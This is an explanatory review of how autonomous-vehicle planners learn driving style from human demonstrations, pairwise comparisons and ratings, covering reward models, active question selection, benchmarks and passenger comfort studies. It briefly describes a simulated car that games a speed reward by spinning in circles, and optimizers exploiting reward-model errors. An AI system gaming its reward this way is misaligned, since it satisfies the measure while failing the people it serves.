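# Learning acceptable driving behavior for autonomous vehicles from human comparisons

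## How human comparisons can teach a car to drive

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Engineers can build in traffic law and a model of how the car moves, but many decisions will still have more than one permissible answer. Researchers have tried to use human judgment to choose among those answers. They record how people drive, or show people two drives through the same situation and ask which is better, then fit the software to the results.

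*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) states that there is "no objectively best way to drive". Suppose a car has to merge before its lane ends, and another car is slightly behind it in the next lane. The ego vehicle (the vehicle whose driving is being judged) can speed up a little and merge ahead, or ease off and merge behind. Both gaps are long enough, and both manoeuvres stay under the speed limit. Merging ahead saves the passenger a few seconds but may force the other driver to brake, while merging behind may irritate whoever is following. Turns across oncoming traffic involve similar choices. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a vehicle making such a turn may wait, creep or proceed, depending on subtle cues from other people.

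Driving style means lasting habits of speed, following distance, acceleration and gap choice. Merging ahead of another car nearly every time is part of a style, but doing it once is not. Comfort is how the ride feels to the occupant, both physically and in perceived safety. Courtesy is consideration for the burden that the ego vehicle's actions place on other road users. A car can be comfortable but discourteous, for example when it merges so smoothly that its passenger doesn't notice, while the driver behind has to brake hard. It can also be courteous but uncomfortable, as when it stops hard to let someone else in. Passengers' answers are therefore good evidence about comfort but rather poor evidence about courtesy.

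### Planners and reward functions

The planner is the part of the system that chooses a trajectory, the ego vehicle's path as a function of time, usually over the next few seconds. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used public benchmark, built from recorded real driving, in which a trajectory is eight points half a second apart. Many planners generate candidate trajectories and pick the one with the highest score. The score comes from a reward function, a formula or network that gives better driving a higher number. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed.

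The simplest reward function is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as progress, harsh braking and distance from the lane centre. The weights are harder to choose than the features because they determine how much harsh braking is acceptable to save a second. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed what a highway driver trades off (following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, frequent lane changes) but said they could not confidently write down a reward for driving well, even though they were competent drivers. They reported that engineers tend to adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. As an example of a badly chosen reward, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, describe a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed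 on a highway and learned to spin rapidly in circles.

### What people can supply

A demonstration is a recording of a person driving, used as an example to copy or explain. It is realistic and contains a lot of information, since every moment includes a speed, a gap and a lane position. But researchers cannot easily collect demonstrations of rare or dangerous situations, and a recording shows only what one driver did on one occasion, not the alternatives. Drivers also may not want an automated car to drive the way they do. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people did not want their automated cars to drive as aggressively as they did.

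Some human demonstrations are bad driving, and a planner that copies raw recordings copies the bad driving too. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a project at the chip company Nvidia, collected clips of human driving that had scored poorly on automatic rule checks and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in context. By their answers, 15.3% of 33,577 two-second windows were failures. Because the clips were chosen for their poor scores, this rate does not describe human driving in general.

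In a pairwise comparison, a person says which of two drives through the same situation is better. This takes less skill than demonstrating, and the person judges the car's driving rather than their own. Simulation also lets researchers ask about situations that nobody should drive for real. However, each answer carries very little information because it is only a choice between two options. Palan and colleagues therefore used demonstrations to find roughly which weights were plausible and comparisons to narrow them down, with an algorithm choosing the most informative questions. Helou and colleagues warn that annotators struggle to judge comfort and speed from a simulation, and their own renderings did not always make clear whether a collision had occurred. Comparisons are also only relative, so someone can prefer one drive to another and still find both unacceptable.

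A rating, a score that a person gives to a single trajectory, can show that both trajectories in a pair are very bad, but the scale can be hard to interpret. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that the expert ratings used by the robotaxi company Waymo are costly to collect and that, without a public rubric, outsiders cannot know what separates a 7 from an 8. The yes-or-no question in *DriveJudge* is the coarsest kind of rating, which makes it easier to interpret but unable to distinguish adequate driving from excellent driving.

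### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Driving was one of its early test cases.

Abbeel and Ng summarized any way of driving by its average features over time, such as how often the car collides and how much time it spends in each lane, with later moments counting for less. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a driver's expected total reward is the same weighted sum of these averages. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary driving policy. It then finds the weights under which the human demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. When the margin falls below a small number ε, some policy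 or mixture of policies in the collection has nearly the same averages as the demonstrator. Its reward is then within ε of the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are, as long as their size is bounded.

In a small driving experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated highway car for two minutes in each of five styles, at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the surrounding traffic. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions above all else, while the "nasty" style aimed to hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the researchers picked a policy for each style by inspection, and every policy reproduced the style demonstrated. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one, which shows that the method will copy whatever driving it is given. The experiment had no true reward to compare with, so the researchers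 judged success by looking at the driving.

The mathematical guarantee covers only behaviour. Abbeel and Ng note that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the reward the driver was pursuing, so the fitted weights may not reflect the driver's values.

In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) applied the idea to data from real drivers. The user drives the car manually, the software fits a cost function to that person's habits, and the planner uses it to compute trajectories in automated mode. Much of the later work does without a reward function and trains a network to copy recorded driving. Guan and colleagues call recorded driving the most scalable source of training data, but a fragile one, because a car that drifts off the recorded path soon meets situations the recordings do not contain.

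### From answers to a reward

Comparisons need a different bridge from data to reward, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring drive A to drive B depend on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

Suppose the reward is progress minus 2 × harsh braking. Drive A has progress 1.0 and harsh braking 0.2, so it scores 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Drive B gets further (1.4) but brakes harder (0.7), so it scores 1.4 − 1.4 = 0. The difference is 0.6, so the model predicts that people will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65% of the time.

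Learning means working backwards from people's answers to the weights. If the unknown braking weight is w, the difference between the two drives is 0.5w − 0.4. A weight of about 2 fits best if 65 of 100 answers favour A, and 0.8 fits best if the answers split evenly. With many pairs and many features, a computer searches for the weights that make the collected answers most probable.

Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the formula's result, so a reward fitted this way can rank drives but doesn't set a threshold for acceptable driving. The formula also can't distinguish a crowd in which everyone leans slightly towards A from one in which 65% firmly want A and 35% firmly want B. In the divided crowd, a weight of 2 may suit hardly anyone.

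Engineers can train a planner on such answers in two ways. They can fit a reward and then optimize the planner against it, which leaves a separate reward function that someone can inspect and test, but also one whose mistakes the optimization may exploit. Or they can adjust the planner directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), which, in the summary of *Controllable Generative Trajectory Prediction via Weak Preference Alignment* (2025), removes the explicit reward model. DPO needs a planner that assigns each trajectory a probability π, and a frozen copy of the starting planner with probabilities π₀. For each pair in which A won, training reduces

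loss = −log σ(β [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. Training raises the probability of A relative to B, compared with the frozen copy, and a larger β keeps the planner closer to that copy.

In this literature, a "preference" may be generated automatically rather than given by a person. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the construction of preference pairs the central design choice, and builders of planners often automate it. *DriveDPO* (2025) takes its pairs from a scoring model, while *VL-DPO* (2026) takes them from a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. *VL-DPO* reports that its planner scored slightly better against human ratings than one trained on human pairs. But the human data had 3 pairs per scene and the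 model generated up to 11, so the improvement may come as much from the number of pairs as from the model's judgment.

### Three ways to grade a trajectory

The oldest way to grade a plan is to measure the average distance, in metres, between the planned positions and the recorded human ones. A good plan to merge ahead of another car gets a poor grade if the recorded driver merged behind it. A planner can also get a better grade than it deserves. *NAVSIM* cites a network that matched the best distance results of its time using only the car's own motion, with no view of the road.

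A rule-based driving score uses fixed checks instead of the recorded path. The *NAVSIM* benchmark uses the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), and *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) uses an extended version, EPDMS. In both, failing a safety check multiplies the whole score by zero, or by one half for some lesser violations. Both scores combine the remaining checks in a weighted average.

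| Check | Role in PDMS | Role in EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | multiplier | multiplier |
| Stays on drivable area | multiplier | multiplier |
| Correct direction of travel | none | multiplier |
| Obeys traffic lights | none | multiplier |
| Progress along the route | weight 5 | weight 5 |
| Time to collision | weight 5 | weight 5 |
| Comfort (limits on acceleration and jerk) | weight 2 | weight 2 |
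| Lane keeping | none | weight 2 |
| Consistency between successive plans | none | weight 2 |

Suppose a van has stopped partly in the lane. One plan moves over to pass it and fails only the lane-keeping test, which a car fails if it stays more than half a metre off centre for over two seconds. This plan's EPDMS is 14/16, or 0.875. Another plan stays centred behind the van and makes only 70% of the possible progress, but its EPDMS is higher, at 14.5/16, or 0.906. The second plan scores higher than the first as long as it makes more than 60% of the possible progress.

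Song and colleagues found real scenes of this kind. They also found that the trained human drivers in the benchmark average only 0.90 to 0.92 on EPDMS, losing most of their points on progress and lane keeping. Cao and colleagues add a filter that removes the penalty for any violation the recorded driver also committed, which the formula Song and colleagues give does not include. With this filter, the sensible pass around the van goes unpenalized only if the recorded driver made it too, so the grade again depends on what one person did.

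Human judgment is the remaining grade, but it is expensive, so researchers mostly use it to check the cheaper ones. Sun and colleagues checked two of these against human-verified preferences for 862 pairs of trajectories. EPDMS agreed with the human preference in 56.5% of pairs, little better than chance, and distance from the human drive agreed in 70.5%. Neither figure should be generalized. Song and colleagues had assembled the pairs from scenes where EPDMS tends to fail, and each pair compares the recorded human drive with an alternative. The distance measure therefore always picks the recorded drive, and its 70.5% is presumably just how often people preferred that drive. Song and colleagues also trained a vision-language judge to imitate human choices. Its 76% accuracy is less impressive given that always picking the recorded drive would have matched 78% of their test labels, though the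 judge did not know which drive that was.

Rule-based scores on ordinary scenes are nearing their ceiling. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a planner that scores 94.6 on PDMS, where human drivers score about 95. This leaves little room for the benchmark to distinguish a considerate planner from a merely competent one.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In open-loop testing, the planner proposes a trajectory for a recorded scene and receives a score. *NAVSIM* holds the plan fixed for four seconds while every other road user repeats its recorded motion. In closed-loop testing, the vehicle follows the plan, in a simulator or on a road, and the planner has to plan again from wherever the vehicle ends up. Small errors can then compound, and other traffic can react.

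Open-loop tests are far easier to run, so it matters whether they predict closed-loop results. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores and found no significant relation between distance error and closed-loop results across seven planners. PDMS had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a closed-loop simulator score, though across only eight planners. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision and road-keeping results of the eight and ranked third on PDMS, but ranked fifth in the simulator, which penalizes driving too slowly. Among the individual checks, progress predicted the closed-loop ranking better than collision avoidance (0.83 against 0.45), probably because nearly all of these planners already avoid collisions in the open-loop test.

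As a compromise, Cao and colleagues render camera views from positions around the point where a planner's first plan might end, ask the planner for a second plan from each, and give more weight to the positions nearest to where the first plan actually ended. Across 83 planners, the correlation with closed-loop scores rose from 0.83 to 0.89. The second stage also reveals problems that don't show up in a single plan. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), additional training raised a planner's score from 50.80 to 56.13 on the hard version of this test, but its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3 in the rendered scenes. A passenger might well feel the car repeatedly changing its path, which a person comparing single four-second clips couldn't see.

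Courtesy is the hardest quality to judge in replayed traffic. When the ego vehicle merges, the driver behind cannot brake in response, because the recording fixes what that driver does. The crowd comparisons that Helou and colleagues collected have the same limitation, since the other vehicles in their videos do not respond to the ego vehicle. Cao and colleagues let surrounding cars react, but none of the nine checks in EPDMS measures the braking or delay that a merge forces on them.

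## The Berkeley driving simulator that chose its own questions

A single comparison carries little information, so software that chooses its pairs carelessly needs a great many answers. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a program, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, that designs its own pairs. It generates two short drives through the same traffic, and a person picks the better one. The program then updates its estimate of what that person wants and searches for the pair whose answer would narrow the estimate most. This method is called active preference-based reward learning, where "active" means that the software picks the questions.

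### The road and the reward

The user looks down on a simulated road with the ego vehicle and another car. As in Abbeel and Ng's work, the reward is a weighted sum of features. The program has to find the weights for features that the researchers wrote by hand, such as the car's position in its lane, heading, speed and distance from other cars.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), a follow-up study with a similar simulated road, lists seven features. Two shrink exponentially as the car moves away from the lane centre and from the edge of the road. The other five cover alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, use of the right-hand lane and reversing. Exponential decay is steepest at first, so the first half-metre of drift from the lane centre changes the feature more than the next. The researchers chose that shape, and users' answers can't change it because they only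 adjust the weights.

Write φ(A) for the list of drive A's feature values, w for the weights, and ψ for φ(A) − φ(B). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the person picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)), where w·ψ is the sum of each feature difference times its weight. This chance depends only on how the two drives differ, so if both keep to the lane equally well, the answer gives the program no information about the weight on lane keeping. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of drives, so the program considers only weight vectors of length one or less.

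### One answer, worked by hand

Suppose there are only two features, speed and the gap to the car ahead, and three candidates for what the user wants. The hurried candidate puts all its weight on speed, the cautious one puts it all on the gap, and the balanced one gives each a weight of 0.7. Before any questions, each candidate has a probability of one third. The program shows the user two drives, A and B. Drive A scores 2 points higher on speed and 2 points lower on the gap, so ψ = (2, −2). The user picks A.

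| Candidate | Weights (speed, gap) | Chance of picking A | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | (1, 0) | 88% | 33% | 59% |
| Balanced | (0.7, 0.7) | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Cautious | (0, 1) | 12% | 33% | 8% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability it gave the answer, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. The equal priors cancel, so the hurried candidate gets 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50 + 0.12) = 0.59. The cautious candidate keeps 8% because the model allows for people sometimes choosing against their preferences.

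Now suppose that drive A had been better on both features, by 3 points each. Under the three candidates, the chance that the user picks A would be 95%, 99% and 95%. If the user does pick A, the candidates' probabilities become 33%, 34% and 33%, almost the same as before, because all three made that answer very likely. Picking B would change the probabilities more, but by the program's estimate the chance of that is below 4%, and a user who picks B has probably made a mistake.

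The real problem has infinitely many candidates, so the program works with a sample of them. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, draw 1,000 weight vectors with a Metropolis algorithm, which walks randomly through the possible weights, spending more time on those that fit the answers so far.

### Which question to ask

Sadigh and colleagues treat the candidates as filling a volume. Each answer shrinks a candidate's share according to how badly that candidate predicted it, and the best question is the one that removes the most volume. Since the program doesn't know the answer in advance, it scores each question by its less helpful answer:

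score = min( average of 1 − P(A), average of 1 − P(B) )

Each average is over the current candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The question that sets speed against the gap scores 0.50 because either answer removes half the volume, while the question with the obvious answer scores 0.04.

The program searches over the cars' starting positions, the other car's movements, and the controls for both versions of the ego vehicle's drive. Every pair must obey the simulated physics. Finding the best series of questions would take too much computation, so the program picks the best next question each time. Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse this shortcut can be. As Bıyık and Sadigh restate it, the shortcut removes at least 90% as much volume as the best strategy would if it asks about 2.3 times as many questions.

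Sadigh and colleagues measure progress by simulating a user with known weights and having the computer answer as that user. They take the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. In the driving task, their method approached the true reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not synthesize them. This is good evidence that the search works, but real people may not follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the simulated users do.

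Sadigh and colleagues also tried the program on a small group of real people, and the reward functions it learned for them were similar. Perhaps people agree about the basics on such a simple road, such as staying in lane and not hitting the other car, or perhaps a handful of features can't express how their tastes differ. The study could not show which explanation was right, because the program had only those features.

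### Questions in batches

The search has to run again after every answer, while the user waits. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that participants in Palan and colleagues' user study raised concerns about the speed. To reduce the waiting, Bıyık and Sadigh prepared ten questions at a time.

The ten most informative questions make a poor batch because they tend to be near-copies of one another. Bıyık and Sadigh instead generate 500,000 pairs of drives in advance and keep the 200 most informative as candidate questions. One of their methods, successive elimination, finds the two most similar questions among the 200, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain.

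In simulations, a batch method needed only a few questions and produced them quickly, but its guarantee is much weaker. Matching 90% of the best strategy's progress may take 23 times as many questions as that strategy, instead of 2.3 times, because the proof assumes the worst case, in which nine of the ten questions in each batch are worthless. The 2024 version selects batches with a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets of dissimilar members. This method outperformed the earlier selection methods.

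Batches also let several people answer at once. Biyik and colleagues recommend this for groups with similar preferences, which avoids fitting one reward to people who disagree.

### Questions that people can answer

The volume rule can give its top score, 0.50, to a question that teaches the program nothing. If drives A and B are identical, each answer has a 50% chance under every candidate, which is all the rule needs to give that score. Bıyık and Sadigh speed up their sampling by replacing the answer probability with min(1, exp(w·ψ)), and if the score uses this approximation too, an identical pair gets zero. Very similar pairs are a more practical problem, because users find them hard to judge and often answer wrongly.

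*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) replaced volume removal with information gain. Information gain is the uncertainty about the user's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the user's weights were known. The subtraction penalizes questions that the user would struggle to answer. In the speed-against-gap question, the two answers are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.68 bits across the three candidates, so the expected gain is 0.32 bits.

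| Question | Chance of A (hurried, balanced, cautious) | Volume score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is faster, B leaves a larger gap | 88%, 50%, 12% | 0.50 | 0.32 bits |
| A is faster and leaves a larger gap | 95%, 99%, 95% | 0.04 | 0.006 bits |
| A and B are identical | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal, and users found the questions easier. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) confirmed the advantage in simulation, where information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Letting users answer "about equal" helped volume removal a lot, but information gain still performed better.

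In the same work, each participant answered the questions and then saw two drives, one optimized for the reward learned with information gain and the other for the reward learned with volume removal. Participants significantly preferred the information gain version, both in driving and in a task where a robot tosses an object. This result is more persuasive than a cosine because users care about how the car drives, not about its weights.

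Wrong answers remain a problem even when the questions are good. The Bradley–Terry update never rules out a candidate entirely, but a run of wrong answers can still leave the true weights ranked far below other candidates. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) discards candidates based on whole batches of answers. It matched or beat existing methods when all the answers were correct, and outperformed them by a wide margin when a large share were wrong.

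### Getting more out of each answer

A user who picks the faster drive may have chosen it because it was faster or because it kept to the lane better. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* adds a second question about which feature mattered. In the worked example, a user who chose A and named speed would strengthen the case for the hurried candidate over the balanced one, which gives both features equal weight. The researchers tested the idea in simulation and in a laboratory study of driving style, and found that the extra question yielded more information sooner and led to driving that better matched users' preferences.

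This study also changed where the drives came from. The researchers sampled reward functions, rejected any that rewarded things like crashing, and computed the best drive for each of 19 plausible ones in 40 traffic situations. They assembled a pool of 7,000 questions from these drives. Every drive in the pool is therefore one that some reasonable driver might want, whereas a free search for informative pairs does not select for sensible driving. However, the pool can only contain contrasts among those 19 reward functions.

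Another option is to have the user show on a slider how strongly they prefer one drive. Erdem Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), compares this with ordinary comparisons that allow ties. In the simulated driving task, the slider did significantly better however the program chose its questions. With randomly chosen questions, it raised the final relative reward from 0.94 to 0.97. Relative reward measures how good the resulting drive is by the invented user's standards, with 1 as the best achievable. Since random questions without a slider already came within 6% of the best drive, clever questions can improve the driving only a little on a task this simple, and mostly save the user time.

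### Starting from a demonstration

Palan and colleagues combine demonstrations with comparisons by first using the demonstrations to assign a higher starting probability to weights under which the person's own driving would score well. In numerical experiments, this was significantly more efficient than active comparisons alone. In their user study, 15 participants rated the combined method as better at learning what they wanted than inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations alone, and preferred to use it. However, they were training a robot arm, so the study shows little about how well the method would work with drivers.

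Driving may well be a harder case. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that people tend to want a car that drives more defensively than they do. Suppose a hurried driver wants a cautious car. The driver's demonstration might set the three candidates from the worked example at 60% hurried, 30% balanced and 10% cautious. If the driver then answers the speed-against-gap question by choosing B, the drive with the larger gap, the cautious candidate rises to only 28%. With equal starting probabilities, the same answer would have raised it to 59%. Further answers would correct the error, but the user would have to spend more time because of the demonstration. Demonstrations are a safer starting point for things like staying on the road, where people presumably want the car to do what they do.

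### Features that nobody wrote by hand

All of these methods assume that the researchers listed the right features. If a user dislikes being boxed in by traffic on both sides and no feature measures it, the program will fit that user's answers using the features it has, such as distance to other cars. More questions won't fix this, because the estimate will settle on the best fit those features allow, which will still be wrong. The program may also assign that estimate a very high probability.

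Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, kept the hand-written features and added a small neural network as another feature. The network and the weights are learned from the same pairwise comparisons. On a driving scenario from the earlier work, the extra feature improved the model's predictions of what users would choose, and each user's learned reward function was different.

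This supports the second explanation of the similar rewards in Sadigh and colleagues' user study, that the features were too coarse. The better predictions are more convincing evidence than the distinctness alone, because a flexible network fitted to a few answers from each person will produce different results for different people even if the differences are only noise. But a learned feature is harder to inspect than one called "distance to other cars", and Katz and colleagues needed a separate analysis to interpret theirs.

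### What later work left in place

Generating questions in batches largely dealt with the wait between them, and choosing questions by information gain made them easier to answer. Learned features relaxed the assumption that researchers know everything that matters, though only for drives like those in the questions. Simple traffic simulations stayed in use for longer. Six years after the Berkeley work, *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) tested its method on a simulated highway where the car could shift left, shift right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The highway was crowded, but the "expert" answering the questions was a neural network given the correct weights.

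The other cars, however many there are, don't respond to the ego vehicle, which makes courtesy as hard to judge as it is in replayed traffic. In the original formulation, the program can choose any movements for them as part of the question. Bıyık and Sadigh fixed those movements in advance to make the drives more realistic.

The view from above shows both gaps in a merge more clearly than the view through any windscreen, but the viewer feels no braking and can't tell how close the other car would seem from the passenger seat. The answers are therefore poor evidence about comfort, and the improvements to question selection don't change that.

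The list of weights is probably the most useful output for an authority that has to approve a vehicle, because an engineer can read and test it. The spread of the remaining candidates shows how certain the program is about one user's preferences, but this is easy to mistake for a measure of safety. Distance to other cars is only one feature in the weighted sum, so enough extra speed can always make up for a smaller gap. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* removed the rewards that favoured crashing before any user saw a question, so that part of the car's good behaviour came from this filtering and not from the comparisons.

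## Passengers judging the ride

Users of the Berkeley program watched the road from above, but Basu and colleagues put people behind a steering wheel to test whether drivers want an autonomous car to drive the way they do.

### Drivers who didn't recognize their own driving

The participants were 15 students, 12 of them aged 18 to 24. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile simulated track in a fixed simulator, with a wheel and pedals and a classroom projection screen. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of the same track in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. None of them knew that their own driving was included. The researchers changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed out some of the steering wobble, because people in a pilot study had recognized their own driving from such details.

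The students rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday preference and similarity to their own driving. The researchers used measurements such as following distance, braking distance and speed through a turn to calculate how defensive each style was.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but six of the 15 did not prefer a different style on any of the four tasks. When the tasks were tested separately, the difference was significant for only two: changing lanes while another car approached fast in the next lane, and turning left at a traffic light. The overall test also seems to treat each person's four answers as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

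The students often misjudged their own driving style. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they had rated closest to their own, but 46% to 67% had identified their own style wrongly. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, but at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving. One student who rode in a replay of their own lane change said it left more room than they would have.

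Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. It's also possible that people who like a drive assume it resembles their own, since the students rated preference and similarity in the same interview. Either explanation is a problem for systems that learn from how their owners drive, like the one Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard built, because owners may not notice that their own driving differs from what they want.

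The gap between how students drove and how they wanted the car to drive varied significantly from task to task, so copying an owner's driving and making everything a little more cautious would not reliably produce the preferred style. In the first task, a lane change around a slowing car, several students drove more defensively than the defensive car. The average preference there was more aggressive than the students' own driving, so extra caution would have been the wrong correction. Having passengers compare or rate rides avoids this problem because they judge the ride directly, although this study compared only four styles, and the best of them may not be what anyone really wanted.

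### Two recorded drivers and a neural network

In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (2022), Peng, Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds put 24 participants, aged 20 to 49, in a simulator with a Jaguar cab on a motion platform, so they could feel the car brake and corner. The participants rode a 15-minute stretch of rural and village road under three controllers. The Defensive and Aggressive controllers replayed drives by two groups of people. The researchers had recruited these drivers partly for their low and high scores, respectively, on a questionnaire about sensation seeking, a taste for risk and intense experience. The third controller, Turner, was a neural network trained on ten people's driving.

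Participants rated the ride from −5 to +5 at each of 24 beeps during each drive. They rated comfort on one day and naturalness, defined as closeness to their own driving, on another. The results are odds ratios, where a ratio of 4 means that if one controller has a 50% chance of scoring above a given level, the other has an 80% chance.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for comfort | Odds ratio for naturalness |
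|---|---|---|
| Defensive over Turner | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Defensive over Aggressive | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Aggressive over Turner | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The Aggressive drive felt clearly more natural than the network's but only slightly more comfortable, and the overall scores after each drive showed no significant difference in comfort between the two. A ride can therefore resemble a passenger's own driving without being pleasant. The difference in comfort between the Defensive and Aggressive drives also depended on the road, with an odds ratio of 2.6 on straight rural roads and 19 on the tightest village bends.

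Turner's speed rose and fell in the same places as Defensive's but fluctuated more sharply and more often. Lane position hardly differed among the three. The network probably lost because of its uneven speed, even though it had learned from human drivers. This doesn't show that machine driving is less comfortable in general, because the study compared one network with two human drives that the researchers had already checked for odd manoeuvres.

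### Personality, age and trust

Peng and colleagues split their participants into 11 high and 13 low sensation seekers. Both groups found Defensive the most comfortable, by similar margins. Low sensation seekers also found Defensive more natural than Aggressive (odds ratio 2.6), while the difference was not significant for high sensation seekers (1.5). But the gap between the two groups, calculated from the published coefficients, is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

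The preference for caution may reverse with age. Peng and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hartwich and colleagues in which drivers aged 25 to 35 favoured replays of their own driving, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster driving. *Simulated driving behavior over the adult age span* offers a likely explanation. Older adults in that study often drove more slowly, braked earlier for intersections, stopped further back and waited longer before moving, probably to compensate for slower mental processing. An automated car that copied an older owner's driving would take these precautions unnecessarily, because it has no such decline to compensate for.

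Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a survey in which people who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that drove as aggressively as they did. Respondents described their own driving, so the survey measured the style they believed they had. The students in Basu's study also wanted a car that drove the way they believed they did.

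Robotaxi passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) liked the consistency of the driving, and one contrasted it with ride-hailing trips, which vary from driver to driver. Adapting the driving to each passenger could remove some of that consistency. *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform for Research* summarizes a trial of real automated shuttles in which passengers' brain activity suggested that they were relaxed, though they said in interviews that they preferred to have an operator on board. The shuttles in such trials travel at no more than 25 km/h, so passengers may not be as relaxed on faster roads.

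### Acceleration and jerk

Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. A passenger feels constant acceleration as a steady press against the seat belt during braking, and feels jerk as a lurch when the driver stamps on the pedal.

In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how much acceleration and jerk people will accept. Their 23 participants sat in a moving simulator with their eyes closed and felt 136 short pulses of motion, forwards, backwards and sideways. They rated each pulse against a reference pulse set at 100, and afterwards matched their ratings to seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible".

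The same paper reviews older limits from sources including Hoberock's 1976 survey of public transport, Förstberg's 2000 study of Swedish trains and ISO 22179, an international standard for adaptive cruise control. *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) adds a recommendation that Scherer and colleagues made in 2016 after testing a real automated car.

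| Origin of the limit | Situation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hoberock | Steady acceleration or braking in public transport | 1.08–1.47 m/s² probably acceptable; jerk above 2.94 m/s³ probably not |
| Förstberg | Sideways acceleration in trains | 20% report discomfort at 0.84 m/s² |
| Scherer and colleagues | Automated car braking for stop signs | No harder than 1.0 m/s² |
| de Winkel and colleagues | Short forward pulses, eyes closed | "Excellent" up to 0.28 m/s², "so-so" up to 1.23, "terrible" above 2.12 |
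| ISO 22179 | Braking by adaptive cruise control | 3.5–5 m/s², depending on speed |

De Winkel's thresholds are 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways motion and 0.10 m/s² lower for backward acceleration, which braking produces. A car that kept its braking within the "so-so" threshold would need about 85 metres to stop from 50 km/h, compared with 19 metres at 5 m/s². A car must therefore be allowed to exceed a comfort limit in an emergency. ISO 22179 gives no empirical basis for its values.

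Surprisingly, pulses with more jerk felt slightly better on average, probably because they were also shorter. Of the 18 participants whose ratings depended on jerk, 12 preferred more of it and six preferred less. Some said a brief pulse hardly mattered, while others disliked the stronger kick. Horn and colleagues also cite driving research by Bellem and colleagues in which jerk affected comfort more than acceleration did, so any single limit on jerk is doubtful.

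Horn and colleagues took 36 people around a test track in a Volkswagen Golf that drove itself along a recorded route. The car used three deceleration profiles. In one, deceleration rose steadily to 1.0 m/s². The other two imitated a professional chauffeur, who would ease off the accelerator, coast for about two seconds and then brake gently. These peaked at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s². Participants rated all three as comfortable. They seemed to prefer the steady profile for stop signs, but the gentler chauffeur profile was most often their overall favourite.

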